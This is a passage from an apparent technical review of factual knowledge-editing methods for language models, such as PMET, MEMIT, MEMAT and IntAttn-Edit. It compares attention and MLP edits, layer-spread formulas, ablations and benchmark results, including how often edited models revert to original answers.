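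The optimizer sometimes got stuck when it could change only the MLP output. Li and colleagues suspected that this restricted the search too much, so they let the optimizer change the attention output as well. However, they concluded that the attention weights should stay fixed.

### From two offsets to one weight update

For each fact, PMET goes through these steps in GPT-J:

1. It adds one adjustable vector, δa, to the attention output and another, δm, to the MLP output. Both act at the last subject token of layer 8.
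2. An optimizer changes the two vectors to lower the loss below.
3. PMET keeps the new MLP output, m + δm, as the target and discards δa.
4. It computes the change to the MLP weights with MEMIT's least-squares formula.
5. It divides the change among layers 3 to 8.

The loss has two terms:

`loss = φ · average[−log p(o* | random text + edit prompt)] + μ · KL`

The first term falls as the new answer becomes more probable. The KL term, like the penalty in ROME, discourages changes to what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". Li and colleagues start with φ at 1 and μ between 0 and 1. Once they have maximized the probability of the new answer, they lower φ to 0.1 and stop when the KL divergence falls below 0.01. Each offset can be at most three quarters the size of the original output.

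In step 4, PMET sets R in MEMIT's formula to the difference between the target MLP outputs and the current ones. It computes the keys as MEMIT does, so a prefix that shifts the key away from k* should weaken a PMET edit too.

The term C₀ protects existing knowledge during an edit. For CounterFact edits in GPT-J, Li and colleagues set the factor in C₀ to 6,000, while Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value for MEMIT. A lower factor lets the new facts change the weights more, which could explain some of PMET's advantage in GPT-J.

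### What happens to the discarded offset

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the two models in the 2023 experiments, run attention and the MLP layer in parallel. Neither reads the other's output from the same layer, and the layer simply adds both to the residual stream. With the offsets, the state after layer 8 is

`h(7) + a + m + δa + δm`

The loss therefore depends only on the sum δa + δm. A single free vector can reach any sum that two can, so in these models the extra freedom has to come from the size limits. With a separate limit on each offset, the total change can be larger.

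The loss also treats the two offsets identically. If both start at zero with the same learning rate, they stay equal until one reaches its limit. As an invented example, suppose the model needs a total shift of length 10 to answer "Lyon". The search could end with 5 in each offset, and PMET would use only the 5 in δm to update the MLP weights. This is inferred from the equations, not measured. In LLaMA-3 or GPT-2 XL, the MLP layer takes the attention output of its own layer as input, so δa also changes the MLP's input and the two offsets are no longer interchangeable.

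### The square-root spread

MEMIT and PMET divide the change over the layers differently. With L as the last edited layer (8 in GPT-J), layer l receives

`MEMIT: R / (L − l + 1)`

`PMET: R / √(L − l + 1)`

At layer 3, the divisor is 6 for MEMIT and √6, or about 2.45, for PMET. Layer 3 therefore writes 16.7% of the gap under MEMIT and 40.8% under PMET. If each edit closes as much of the gap as it writes, and the method measures what remains before the next edit, the six layers contribute as follows:

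| Layer | MEMIT, share of remaining gap | PMET, share of remaining gap | MEMIT, share of whole gap | PMET, share of whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 40.8% | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 44.7% | 16.7% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 57.7% | 16.7% | 9.4% |
| 7 | 50.0% | 70.7% | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 16.7% | 2.0% |

The assumption suits MEMIT because MEMIT measures its gap in the hidden state after layer 8, which includes everything layers 3 to 7 wrote. PMET measures its gap in the MLP output of layer 8. What layer 3 writes goes into the residual stream and not into that output, so it may hardly reduce the gap. If the earlier edits did not reduce it at all, the six layers together would write about 3.6 times the gap. The true total depends on how the MLP in layer 8 responds to the earlier edits, but PMET could write considerably more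 than its target requires.

A larger share may be necessary because a vector optimized for layer 8 does not work well in earlier layers. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested this on 200 CounterFact facts in three models, using MEMIT's method of spreading an edit evenly across layers. They replaced the MLP output of one layer at a time with the output the edit was meant to produce there, and measured how much the new answer's probability rose. The gain was close to 1.0 in the last edited layer, below 0.7 in all the other layers and below 0.1 in the first. When they optimized a separate vector for each layer, the gain was close to 1.0 everywhere.

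### The argument for leaving attention weights alone

Li and colleagues argue that attention is a general extractor whose weights hold patterns for pulling out knowledge and need no update when a single fact changes. To support this, they ran GPT-J on 1,209 factual statements. At the last position, they compared the state entering each layer with the attention output and then with the MLP output.

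They used two measures of similarity. One was the cosine similarity of the vectors. For the other, they decoded each vector into its 50 most probable words and compared the lists:

`J = words in both lists / distinct words in either list`

If two lists share 25 words, J is 25/75, or 0.33.

The attention and MLP outputs both changed often in the first 15 layers. After that, the MLP outputs settled into a steady direction while the attention outputs kept changing. Li and colleagues assume that similar states contain consistent knowledge, and conclude that attention keeps extracting different kinds of knowledge, whereas MLP layers mostly supply their own.

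The changes in attention output do not show that heads store no facts. Suppose attention writes "city" at the last position in layer 18 and "Paris" in layer 20. The output changes whether the head in layer 20 read "Paris" from the state at "France" or produced it from its own France–Paris mapping. The measurement involves no intervention, and it averages over all the heads in a layer, so it could miss a few heads that store facts. It also covers only the last position, so it gives little evidence about early attention, which acts at the subject tokens.

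Evidence from the same model weighs against updating only MLP weights, since Geva and colleagues found heads in GPT-J whose own weights link subject tokens to answers. Li and colleagues conclude that attention stores "a small amount of factual knowledge" but claim that editors can ignore it.

This assumption may be weaker for newer models. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) applied causal tracing to Qwen2.5-7B and found that attention's contribution to recall peaked within the first five layers and then quickly fell. It proposes that attention may also work as a key-value memory. *ACE* likewise reports that both attention and MLP layers can store knowledge, based on GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. As with the earlier tracing in Qwen models, early attention may only help an MLP layer look up the fact. Whether attention stores the fact or helps look it up, its role would matter to an editing method that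 doesn't update attention weights.

### Results against MEMIT

The main comparison in *PMET* used 10,000 CounterFact edits made at once:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-J | PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |
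| GPT-NeoX (20B) | PMET | 98.4 | 89.4 | 70.3 |

In GPT-J, PMET scored 4.2 points higher than MEMIT on generalization and 2.3 points lower on specificity. Its combined score, the harmonic mean of the three measures, was slightly higher (86.2 against 85.8). The generalization gain was larger in GPT-NeoX, where the difference in specificity was within the margin of error. Across 17 batch sizes from 1 to 10,000 edits in GPT-J, PMET again had slightly lower specificity than MEMIT but did better on the other measures. On 10,000 ZsRE edits, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

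In 2025, Li and colleagues ran both methods again on batches of edits in three models:

| Model | Method | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | MEMIT | 74.12 | 84.18 | 86.57 | 82.58 |
| Llama3-8B | PMET | 86.22 | 77.72 | 83.49 | 80.73 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 87.14 | 74.05 | 95.90 | 89.06 |
| GPT-J | PMET | 92.48 | 71.41 | 89.24 | 82.69 |
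| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 65.86 | 70.01 | 62.46 | 57.59 |
| GPT-2 XL | PMET | 70.45 | 66.42 | 60.25 | 56.29 |

On CounterFact, PMET again generalized better but was less specific in all three models. On ZsRE, PMET was behind in all three, including GPT-J, where it had been slightly ahead in 2023. The 2023 experiments used separate settings for ZsRE, so tuning may explain the change.

In the same work, PMET had a much larger lead over MEMIT on Llama3-8B when the edits came in 20 successive batches of 100 facts, with an efficacy of 99.47% against 65.65%. However, the MEMIT scores for that test came from another paper, so the comparison is less reliable.

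### What the ablations show

Li and colleagues changed one part of PMET at a time in GPT-J to see which part produced the gains. The table shows generalization and specificity on CounterFact for three batch sizes:

| Variant | Generalization, 1,000 edits | 5,623 edits | 10,000 edits | Specificity, 1,000 edits | 5,623 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 96.1 | 94.5 | 92.8 | 80.1 | 74.2 | 71.4 |
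| No attention offset | 96.6 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 79.1 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| Attention weights updated too | 96.8 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 78.9 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| Even spread | 86.7 | 82.2 | 78.4 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 77.3 |

Removing the attention offset lowered generalization by 3.8 points at 10,000 edits but raised it slightly at 1,000 and 5,623. At the two smaller sizes, removing it lowered specificity by 1.0 and 2.2 points. Optimizing attention together with the MLP layer therefore helps a little, and which metric it improves depends on the number of edits.

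How the change is spread across layers matters far more. Dividing it evenly, as MEMIT does, lowered generalization by 14.4 points at 10,000 edits and raised specificity by 5.9. Li and colleagues also found that the even spread made the weight changes much smaller. Much of PMET's gain in generalization therefore comes from larger updates, which also do more damage to other facts.

With the even spread, PMET generalized worse than MEMIT (78.4 against 88.6), even though its C₀ setting protected the old knowledge less. This would make sense if the discarded attention offset had carried part of the needed change. However, the weight changes were almost the same size with and without that offset. If the MLP layer had to take over everything attention would have carried, its update should have grown. The size limit on δm or the fixed number of optimization steps (30) may have prevented that growth.

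The ablations do not test MEMIT's target with the square-root spread. If that combination performed as well as PMET, the gain would come from the new spread alone, not from the separate MLP target.

The 2025 experiments provide a partial check with BLUE, which edits only the first and last of the usual layers and optimizes a separate target for each. In GPT-J, BLUE improved MEMIT's generalization by about 10 points but lowered PMET's from 92.48% to 87.24%, while raising PMET's specificity from 71.41% to 73.32%. Li and colleagues suggest that PMET's square-root spread already preserves more of the edit, and that two layers may be too few to hold the full change when the optimization includes attention states but the update changes only MLP weights.

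### The variant that did update attention weights

One of the ablated variants also updates attention weights. It keeps both targets and applies the least-squares formula to the MLP matrix and the attention output matrix in each layer. The attention output matrix turns the combined results of a layer's heads into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. Its key is the vector that enters it at the last subject token, and its target is a + δa.

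At 10,000 edits, this raised generalization by 0.7 points and lowered specificity by 2.8. It lowered specificity by 1.2 points at 1,000 edits and by 3.4 at 5,623. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights store general extraction patterns along with a few facts, so changing them strengthens recall of similar facts but disturbs the extraction of unrelated ones.

The loss of specificity could also come from changing more weights, since the variant adds an attention update to an MLP update of nearly the same size. A comparison that kept the total weight change constant would separate the two explanations. The standard scores would hardly show a benefit against reversion, since efficacy was already 99.5% with and without the attention update.

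### PMET on prompts that bring the original answer back

Li and colleagues warned in 2023 that good scores do not prove that a model has absorbed an edit. In their example, a model edited to name Rishi Sunak instead of Theresa May as British prime minister might still write that the prime minister is British and not Indian.

Xie and colleagues later tested PMET with prefixes built from the original answer. In LLaMA3-8B on CounterFact, PMET did worse than ROME and MEMIT with all three prefixes, but the order changes in other settings. Each cell below gives the percentage of prompts on which the model returned to the original answer, for PMET, ROME and MEMIT in that order:

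| Model and dataset | Summary prefix | Repetition prefix | Question prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, CounterFact | 70.33 / 54.95 / 52.75 | 66.67 / 61.74 / 40.15 | 39.29 / 38.37 / 37.21 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ZsRE | 38.03 / 33.80 / 43.66 | 47.59 / 33.13 / 46.39 | 41.89 / 52.70 / 28.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 47.62 / 55.95 / 34.52 | 47.40 / 52.60 / 30.73 | 43.21 / 64.20 / 37.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 36.84 / 39.47 / 52.63 | 31.54 / 38.93 / 42.95 | 30.77 / 48.35 / 31.87 |
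| Qwen2.5-14B, CounterFact | 75.79 / 59.52 / 74.21 | 73.71 / 48.72 / 79.49 | 65.22 / 68.48 / 66.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ZsRE | 27.27 / 40.91 / 31.82 | 19.05 / 61.90 / 66.67 | 26.67 / 26.67 / 46.67 |

PMET reverted more often than MEMIT in nine of the 18 comparisons and less often in the other nine. It reverted more often than ROME in seven, less often in ten and equally often in one. In Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact, PMET reverted less often than ROME and more often than MEMIT with all three prefixes. In LLaMA3-8B on ZsRE, MEMIT reverted most often with the summary prefix, PMET with the repetition prefix and ROME with the question prefix.

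Selecting prompts on which ROME, MEMIT or MEND had failed should slightly favour PMET, so its higher rates on CounterFact are harder to dismiss than its lower rates elsewhere.

The low rates on ZsRE also make PMET look more successful than it was. With the repetition prefix in Qwen2.5-14B, the PMET-edited model gave the original answer on only 19.05% of prompts, but the original answer was more probable than the new one on 80.95%. These figures are consistent with 4 and 17 prompts out of 21. In most cases, the edit failed and the model gave a third answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original answer was more probable than the new one on 65.10% of the same kind of prompts after PMET edits, compared with 55.03% after either ROME or MEMIT edits.

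On LLaMA3-8B, PMET's edits also look somewhat weaker before any prefix is added. In the summary set, the new answer ranked above the original on 85.59% of paraphrases, versus 94.92% for ROME and 94.07% for MEMIT. A smaller margin between the two answers could make reversion more likely. But MEND had a much lower paraphrase score (65.25%) and reverted less often (35.16%), so weak edits alone do not explain the differences between methods.

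These results show no consistent benefit from PMET, which is unsurprising because PMET writes through the same kind of keys as MEMIT and also leaves the attention weights unchanged. They don't show whether changing attention weights would help, because Xie and colleagues tested the standard method, and Li and colleagues did not run their attention-updating variant on prompts of this kind.

Even that test would not have changed the late attention heads. The variant changes the attention output matrices in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, where early attention helps build the subject's state. Xie and colleagues examined whether heads in layers 23 to 31 of the 32-layer LLaMA3-8B write the original answer after ROME edits.

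## Methods that change attention or target other recall paths

Most editing methods covered so far change only MLP weights. PMET optimizes attention states but updates only MLP weights, SADR limits drift in attention heads through the vector it writes into an MLP layer, and CaKE trains small matrices added to MLP layers. If attention heads bring the original answer back, changing the heads would be a more direct remedy.

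### What there is to change in a head

At the last position, an attention head adds this vector to the residual stream:

`W_O · ( Σ α_k W_V h_k + ω )`

Here α_k and h_k are the attention weights and states from before, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices that make up W_VO. The term ω, which ordinary heads lack, is a fixed correction vector that an editor can add. An editor has three options:

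- Changing the query and key weights, which determine α_k, changes where the head looks.
- Changing the value or output matrix changes what the head writes when it looks there.
- Adding ω shifts the head's output by the same amount in every prompt.

In the worked example with invented numbers, one head read "France" with an attention weight of 0.3 and added 1.5 to the score of "Paris". Halving that weight would lower the score by 0.75, but it would also halve everything else the head reads from "France". A correction ω that lowers the score of "Paris" by 1.5 would lower it by the same amount after the prompt "The Louvre is in the city of". Only a change to the value or output matrix can target the state at "France", much as ROME targets a key in an MLP layer.

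### AttnEdit: fine-tuning one late layer

In an appendix to the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues tried editing attention instead of MLP layers. Their tracing suggested that late attention only reads out what the MLP layers have recalled. If so, editing that attention should teach the model to repeat the edited sentence without teaching it the fact.

Meng and colleagues' method AttnEdit fine-tunes the query, key and value weights of all heads in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, where attention had its strongest effect in causal tracing. After each training step it clamps every weight to within 0.001 of its original value. They chose this limit to keep spillover into other facts from inflating the success and generalization scores.

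AttnEdit learned the edit prompt but failed on paraphrases and open-ended prompts. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the AttnEdit model completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with Rome. When prompted about what the Eiffel Tower is, it generated text that described the tower as a symbol of France and mentioned Paris, while the ROME-edited model's text described it as the symbol of Rome. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", the AttnEdit model's completion placed the tower opposite itself, and the ROME-edited model's placed it opposite St. Peter's Basilica.

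The result fits the hypothesis, because the state at "Eiffel Tower" still holds the old information and other prompts can read it out. But AttnEdit differs from ROME in training procedure as well as edit location. Fine-tuning MLP weights under a similar constraint also generalized poorly. In GPT-2 Medium, the new answer beat the original on 68.5% of paraphrases, compared with 96.4% for ROME. In GPT-2 Large, the figures were 63.0% and 96.3%. Some of AttnEdit's failure may therefore come from constrained fine-tuning.

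AttnEdit also edited only layer 33, which has 25 of the model's 1,200 heads, while Geva and colleagues found heads with their own subject-to-answer mappings spread over layers 24 to 45. AttnEdit did not change the output matrix.

Meng and colleagues did not put text about the original answer before their prompts. Old associations still returned in the sample that mentions Paris, but it is one sample, and it doesn't include the claim that the tower is in Paris.

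### MEMAT: corrections to 16 heads after MEMIT

MEMAT starts with an ordinary MEMIT edit and then adjusts some attention heads. Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, developed it on Åguila-7B, a model with 6.85 billion parameters, and tested it in English and Catalan. It works in three steps:

1. MEMIT edits a set of facts, usually 1,000, into the MLP layers, using prompts in one language.
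2. For every head in the model, a simple classifier learns to tell statements that end in the new answer from statements that end in the original one. It sees only what the head computes at the last token.
3. An optimizer finds a correction ω for each of the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

The best classifiers were right 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about equally well when the classifier's language differed from the language of the edit.

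The optimizer uses much the same objective as ROME's, plus a penalty on large corrections. MEMAT optimizes a single set of 16 correction vectors for all 1,000 facts together, whereas MEMIT optimizes a separate target for each fact.

The table shows scores after 1,000 edits in Catalan. The margin is the average probability of the new answer minus that of the original, in percentage points.

| Method | Efficacy, Catalan | Efficacy, English | Paraphrases, English | Margin on paraphrases, English | Specificity, English |
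|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.5 | 26.5 | 30.4 | −5.5 | 73.9 |
| PMET | 95.6 | 80.4 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 73.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 22.2 | 71.8 |
| MEMAT, corrections trained in Catalan | 97.8 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 27.8 | 72.7 |
| MEMAT, corrections trained in English | 97.6 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 32.2 | 73.4 |
| MEMAT, Catalan corrections from other facts | 97.6 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 31.6 | 73.7 |

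MEMAT's gains in efficacy and generalization are small, and some are within the margin of error. The margin by which the model prefers the new answer grows more, by 5.6 to 10 points on English paraphrases. MEMAT mostly makes the model more confident in new answers that it already preferred.

MEMIT's edits carried over from Catalan to English fairly well, but less well when the subject's name splits into different tokens in the two languages. This is expected, because the edits work through the key at the last subject token. The corrections do not depend on the subject's tokens in this way.

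For the last row of the table, Tamayo and colleagues optimized corrections on one set of facts, then edited a different set with MEMIT and added the old corrections. These helped about as much as corrections trained on the edited facts, so they can't work by storing those facts. With reused corrections, MEMAT also stayed ahead of MEMIT as the number of edits grew towards 10,000, although both methods got worse.

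The corrections may simply make the model more likely to state facts in general. After English edits with MEMIT, the model's top word was correct on 9.6% of English prompts about similar subjects, whose facts had not been edited. The figure was 9.8% for the unedited model and 13.8% with MEMAT. Baser and colleagues' learned prefix also raised recall in unedited models.

MEMAT's corrections could work against an edit in some contexts. On prompts about similar subjects, where the original answer is the right one, the corrections raised that answer. If added text shifts the key at "France" and most of the edit's signal for "Lyon" disappears, the same corrections might raise "Paris". Tamayo and colleagues tested MEMAT only on CounterFact's usual prompts, which aren't designed to bring the original answer back, so its effect on reversion is unknown.

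The choice of heads may not matter much either. MEMAT selects heads with a procedure from work on truthfulness, where Wang and Veitch found that random heads often did just as well. Tamayo and colleagues compared sets of 8, 16, 32 and 48 selected heads. Comparing 16 selected heads with 16 random ones would show whether the selection helps.

### IntAttn-Edit: one memory formula for both modules

*Balancing Knowledge Updates* introduces IntAttn-Edit, which treats the attention output matrix as a key-value memory and updates it with the same kind of formula that MEMIT uses for MLP weights. The paper presents this as the first extension of the key-value approach to attention, but the ablated PMET variant from 2023 had already updated the same matrix in this way.

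The new part is how the method shares the edit between the two modules. It uses causal tracing to measure how much restoring each layer's output recovers the gap in logits between the right answer r and a common wrong answer r′:

`LD = (gap when restored − gap when corrupted) / (gap when clean − gap when corrupted)`

A value of 0 means that restoring the layer does nothing, and 1 means that it recovers the whole gap. The method adds these values up over the layers of each module and computes attention's share:

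`α = Σ LD(attention) / (Σ LD(MLP) + Σ LD(attention))`

It then scales the two updates:

`W'_mlp = W_mlp + (1 − α)·Δ_mlp,  W'_attn = W_attn + α·Δ_attn`

The method edits MLP layers 4 to 8 in both Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It also edits attention layers 2 to 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and 3 to 6 in Mistral-7B. The value of α is 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B.

The factor α is only a rough estimate of where knowledge is stored. Restoring layer 3 and restoring layer 4 can recover the same information, which the sums then count twice. As in the earlier work on Qwen models, tracing also does not show whether early attention stores a fact or only helps an MLP layer look it up.

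The choice of layers matters more for reversion. IntAttn-Edit edits early attention because attention's effect in the Qwen tracing peaked in the first five layers, and it changes no attention layer above layer 6 in either model. Xie and colleagues attributed reversion to heads that act in late layers at the last position, and IntAttn-Edit leaves those heads' weights unchanged.

The method could still help indirectly, by making the state at the subject favour the new answer more strongly before late heads read it. But the attention key directly contains what the heads have gathered from earlier tokens, so a prefix about the original answer might shift this key at least as much as it shifts the MLP key.

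The table compares edit success on ZsRE, the share of edit prompts for which the model's answer is the new one, for three batch sizes:

| Method | Mistral, 100 edits | Mistral, 300 | Mistral, 500 | Qwen, 100 edits | Qwen, 300 | Qwen, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 91.66 | 84.29 | 83.58 | 95.43 | 91.44 | 91.06 |
| AlphaEdit | 85.10 | 73.16 | 57.49 | 96.87 | 94.98 | 86.89 |
| IntAttn-Edit | 92.70 | 87.75 | 86.15 | 96.98 | 93.96 | 92.10 |

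IntAttn-Edit beat MEMIT by 1.0 to 3.5 points. According to the paper's text, IntAttn-Edit had the best edit success on ZsRE at every batch size, but AlphaEdit was ahead in Qwen at 300 edits. IntAttn-Edit's portability score, which measures whether an edit carries over to other prompts, was less than two points higher than MEMIT's in every ZsRE setting.

The advantage was larger on a second dataset, which contains invented facts based on Wikidata. With 500 edits in Mistral, edit success was 77.81% for IntAttn-Edit and 72.16% for MEMIT. Mistral is the model in which attention receives only a tenth of the update, so the size of the gain does not correspond to attention's measured share of the knowledge.

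The paper also varied α between 0 (only MLP layers) and 1 (only attention). Edit success and portability were best at moderate values, while a larger share for attention slightly improved the scores for unrelated facts and fluency. Since the two shares add up to one, more attention editing also means less MLP editing, so these tests can't show which change helps.

*Balancing Knowledge Updates* argues that editing MLP layers alone leaves outdated knowledge behind, so reversion would be a natural test. Its evaluation measures new answers, unchanged unrelated answers and fluency, but not how often the original answers return on prompts designed to bring them back. Like MEMIT, the method only adds to the old weights, but it does so in both the MLP and attention modules.

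### Steering attention outputs

Cao and colleagues found that attention in the middle and late layers accounts for most of the new answer's gain, and they designed MEGA around this finding. MEGA steers what attention adds to the residual stream in those layers while the model runs, without changing any weights. Of the recent methods, it acts closest to the layers implicated in the reversion studies. Cao and colleagues report strong results on the usual editing metrics for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, using CounterFact and a dataset called Popular, but these metrics don't measure how MEGA behaves when the prompt favours the original answer.

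Steering does not change the weights, so any information the model had about the original fact is still there when steering is off. The method would have to recognize every prompt that needs the edit, including those that refer to the subject only indirectly.

Editing methods still usually target MLP layers. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), for example, assumes that models encode facts mainly in MLP layers, and seeks a weight change for the subject's key in the same way as ROME and MEMIT.

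### Editing where the relation has arrived

An edit at the last subject token usually acts before the model has processed the relation. A ROME edit that makes the footballer Marco Reus a citizen of Britain can therefore also change the model's predictions about his wife.

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this over-generalizing and propose editing at the last relation token. To find where to edit, they repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation tokens instead of the subject.

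Restoring outputs at the last relation token recovered an average across layers of 2.23 percentage points of the original answer's probability in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 points in GPT-J. No other position recovered more than 0.06 points in either model. The pattern also holds in Llama-2 (7B), but the effect is tiny, with only 0.06 points recovered at the last relation token. That token was also the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so some of this concentration would appear regardless of what the model stores there.

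Liu and colleagues also decoded the state at this position with the logit lens. For each relation, they collected 200 possible answers from Wikidata, such as countries, and measured what share of the top 50 decoded words were among them. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Removing MLP outputs at that position lowered the share much more than removing attention outputs.

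This is consistent with Chughtai and colleagues' description of relation heads and late MLP layers that raise the scores of a whole category of answers. It doesn't show that the model recalls a particular fact at the last relation token.

The RETS method changes MLP weights in a middle-to-late layer, using the key at the last relation token. Because prompts about other people's citizenship produce similar keys there, RETS adds an optimization term that increases the difference between such prompts, so that the edit applies only to the chosen subject.

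On CounterFact prompts about other facts of the edited subject, RETS beat earlier methods of this kind by more than 30%, and it stayed competitive on the standard scores. These prompts test for spillover, the opposite failure to reversion. An edit to Marco Reus's citizenship that leaves answers about his wife unchanged may or may not hold after a paragraph about Germany. The key at the last position depends on the whole prompt, which could make a RETS edit more sensitive to added text than a ROME edit.

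### Asking for the relation

Asking for the relation is another way to check whether a model has absorbed a fact. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RaKE, a benchmark built from the 21,919 CounterFact edits. An ordinary edit might change the twin city of Lyon from Beirut to Manila. RaKE also tests whether the edited model completes "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city". It can test the reverse by editing the relation prompt and then asking for Lyon's twin city.

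The table shows two scores for each kind of prompt. Success is the share of cases in which the desired word is more probable than its alternative, and the margin is the average difference between their probabilities, in percentage points. KN is an earlier method that changes individual neurons in MLP layers.

| Edit made through | Model and method | Asking for the answer, success | Margin | Asking for the relation, success | Margin |
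|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer prompt | GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.93 | 97.94 | 96.12 | 0.17 |
| Answer prompt | GPT-2 XL, KN | 30.45 | −2.08 | 83.42 | 0.08 |
| Answer prompt | GPT-J, ROME | 99.99 | 99.49 | 91.37 | 0.13 |
| Relation prompt | GPT-2 XL, ROME | 27.92 | −3.70 | 99.99 | 86.70 |
| Relation prompt | GPT-J, ROME | 30.95 | −3.83 | 100.00 | 98.51 |

The success score on relation prompts is nearly meaningless. KN mostly failed to change the answer at all, yet it still passed the relation test in 83% of cases. After an ordinary ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the model passed 96% of the time, but the margin was only 0.17 points, compared with almost 98 points when the prompt asked for the answer, so the edit had hardly any effect on relation prompts.

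Edits made through the relation prompt took hold almost perfectly, but they failed more visibly in the other direction. When the prompt asked for the answer, the edited GPT-2 XL still preferred the original answer in about 72% of cases. These failures show that a model can produce the edited fact in one form while keeping the old version in another. They are not reversion in the sense used for ROME and MEMIT edits, because in these cases the edit never changed the model's response to the answer prompt.

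Wei and colleagues attribute these failures to attention weights that the editing methods leave unchanged. They traced the unedited GPT-2 XL with noise on the relation tokens and found a strong effect in middle attention layers at the last noisy token. When they severed attention modules, the largest differences came in layers 10 to 20, and they conclude that these layers help store relations.

Alternatively, attention in these layers may move relation information towards the last position, as Geva and colleagues describe in their account of relation propagation. Both explanations predict a drop when attention is missing. Wei and colleagues did not edit attention weights, so it remains untested whether doing so would improve results on the relation prompts. Their conclusion is also in some tension with Liu and colleagues' finding, in the same model, that MLP layers contribute more than attention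 to relation knowledge at the last token.

### The case for editing only the lookup layers

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that an edit is more robust when it changes only the MLP layers that look the fact up and leaves the attention heads alone. The opposing argument is that an edit should include the heads if they hold some of the fact.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose which weights to edit. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, ranks components by their effect on the model's answer. They suspect that it favours extraction components, because many facts share these components and they directly affect the output. Their alternative looks for the components that perform fact lookup, the process that puts the fact into the subject's state.

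They applied it in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with a different procedure for each of two datasets:

- The sports data covers 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the model's internal states, and chose the MLP layers at which accuracy rises sharply.
- For CounterFact, which has too many different answers for such classifiers, they first found the heads and MLP layers that directly affect the lead of the right answer over a wrong one. They then chose the MLP layers with the largest effect through those components.

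The edits use fine-tuning, restricted to the chosen weights:

`L = λ₁·L_injection + λ₂·L_retain + λ₃·L_SFT`

The first term rewards the new answers, the second keeps other facts of the same kind correct, and the third preserves predictions on ordinary text. The edits covered sets of 16 or 64 facts. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections contained the same number of weights, so differences among them cannot be due to the number of editable weights. Other baselines trained all MLP layers or the whole model.

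Two of their tests go beyond paraphrases. In the multiple-choice test, the model is given some worked examples and then picks an athlete's sport from football, baseball, basketball and golf. In the relearning test, they retrain the edited model on the original answers for half of the edited facts and check whether it also recovers the original answers for the other half. If it does, the edit had hidden the old facts without removing them. The relearning test resembles the mask of Holmov and colleagues, which learned from some edits how to reverse others.

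Guo and colleagues report that lookup edits to individual athletes were the most robust against both tests, averaged over the three models. They report that lookup edits on CounterFact also gave better results across prompt formats, and that relearning was slower or did not occur. Classifiers trained on the edited models' internal states also detected the new answer more often after lookup edits. Edits placed by output tracing often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing poorly predicts where an edit will work.

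The multiple-choice sports test comes closer to a reversion test than anything reported for MEMAT, IntAttn-Edit or RETS, because its prompt lists the original answer. The prompt also lists the new answer, so simple copying favours neither. The prefixes that Xie and colleagues used name only the original answer, so the sports test is a fairer check on recall from weights but a milder test overall.

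The proposed explanation also accounts for AttnEdit. If training changes how the model reads "basketball" from the athlete's state, the model can learn to answer "baseball" in one format while the state still contains "basketball". The model can then return the old sport when the question is in another format. Changing the lookup layers replaces the information before any head reads it.

The robustness of lookup edits is some evidence that attention heads don't hold large independent stores of facts. A head with its own mapping from athletes to sports would keep that mapping after the edit and should make the model more likely to choose the original answer in the multiple-choice test. But the sports data has only three original answers, and Guo and colleagues did not test their lookup edits with prefixes that name only the original answer. Their edits also adjust several MLP layers by gradient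 descent, with a penalty that protects other facts, so the result does not show that ROME or MEMIT would be robust if they edited the same layers.
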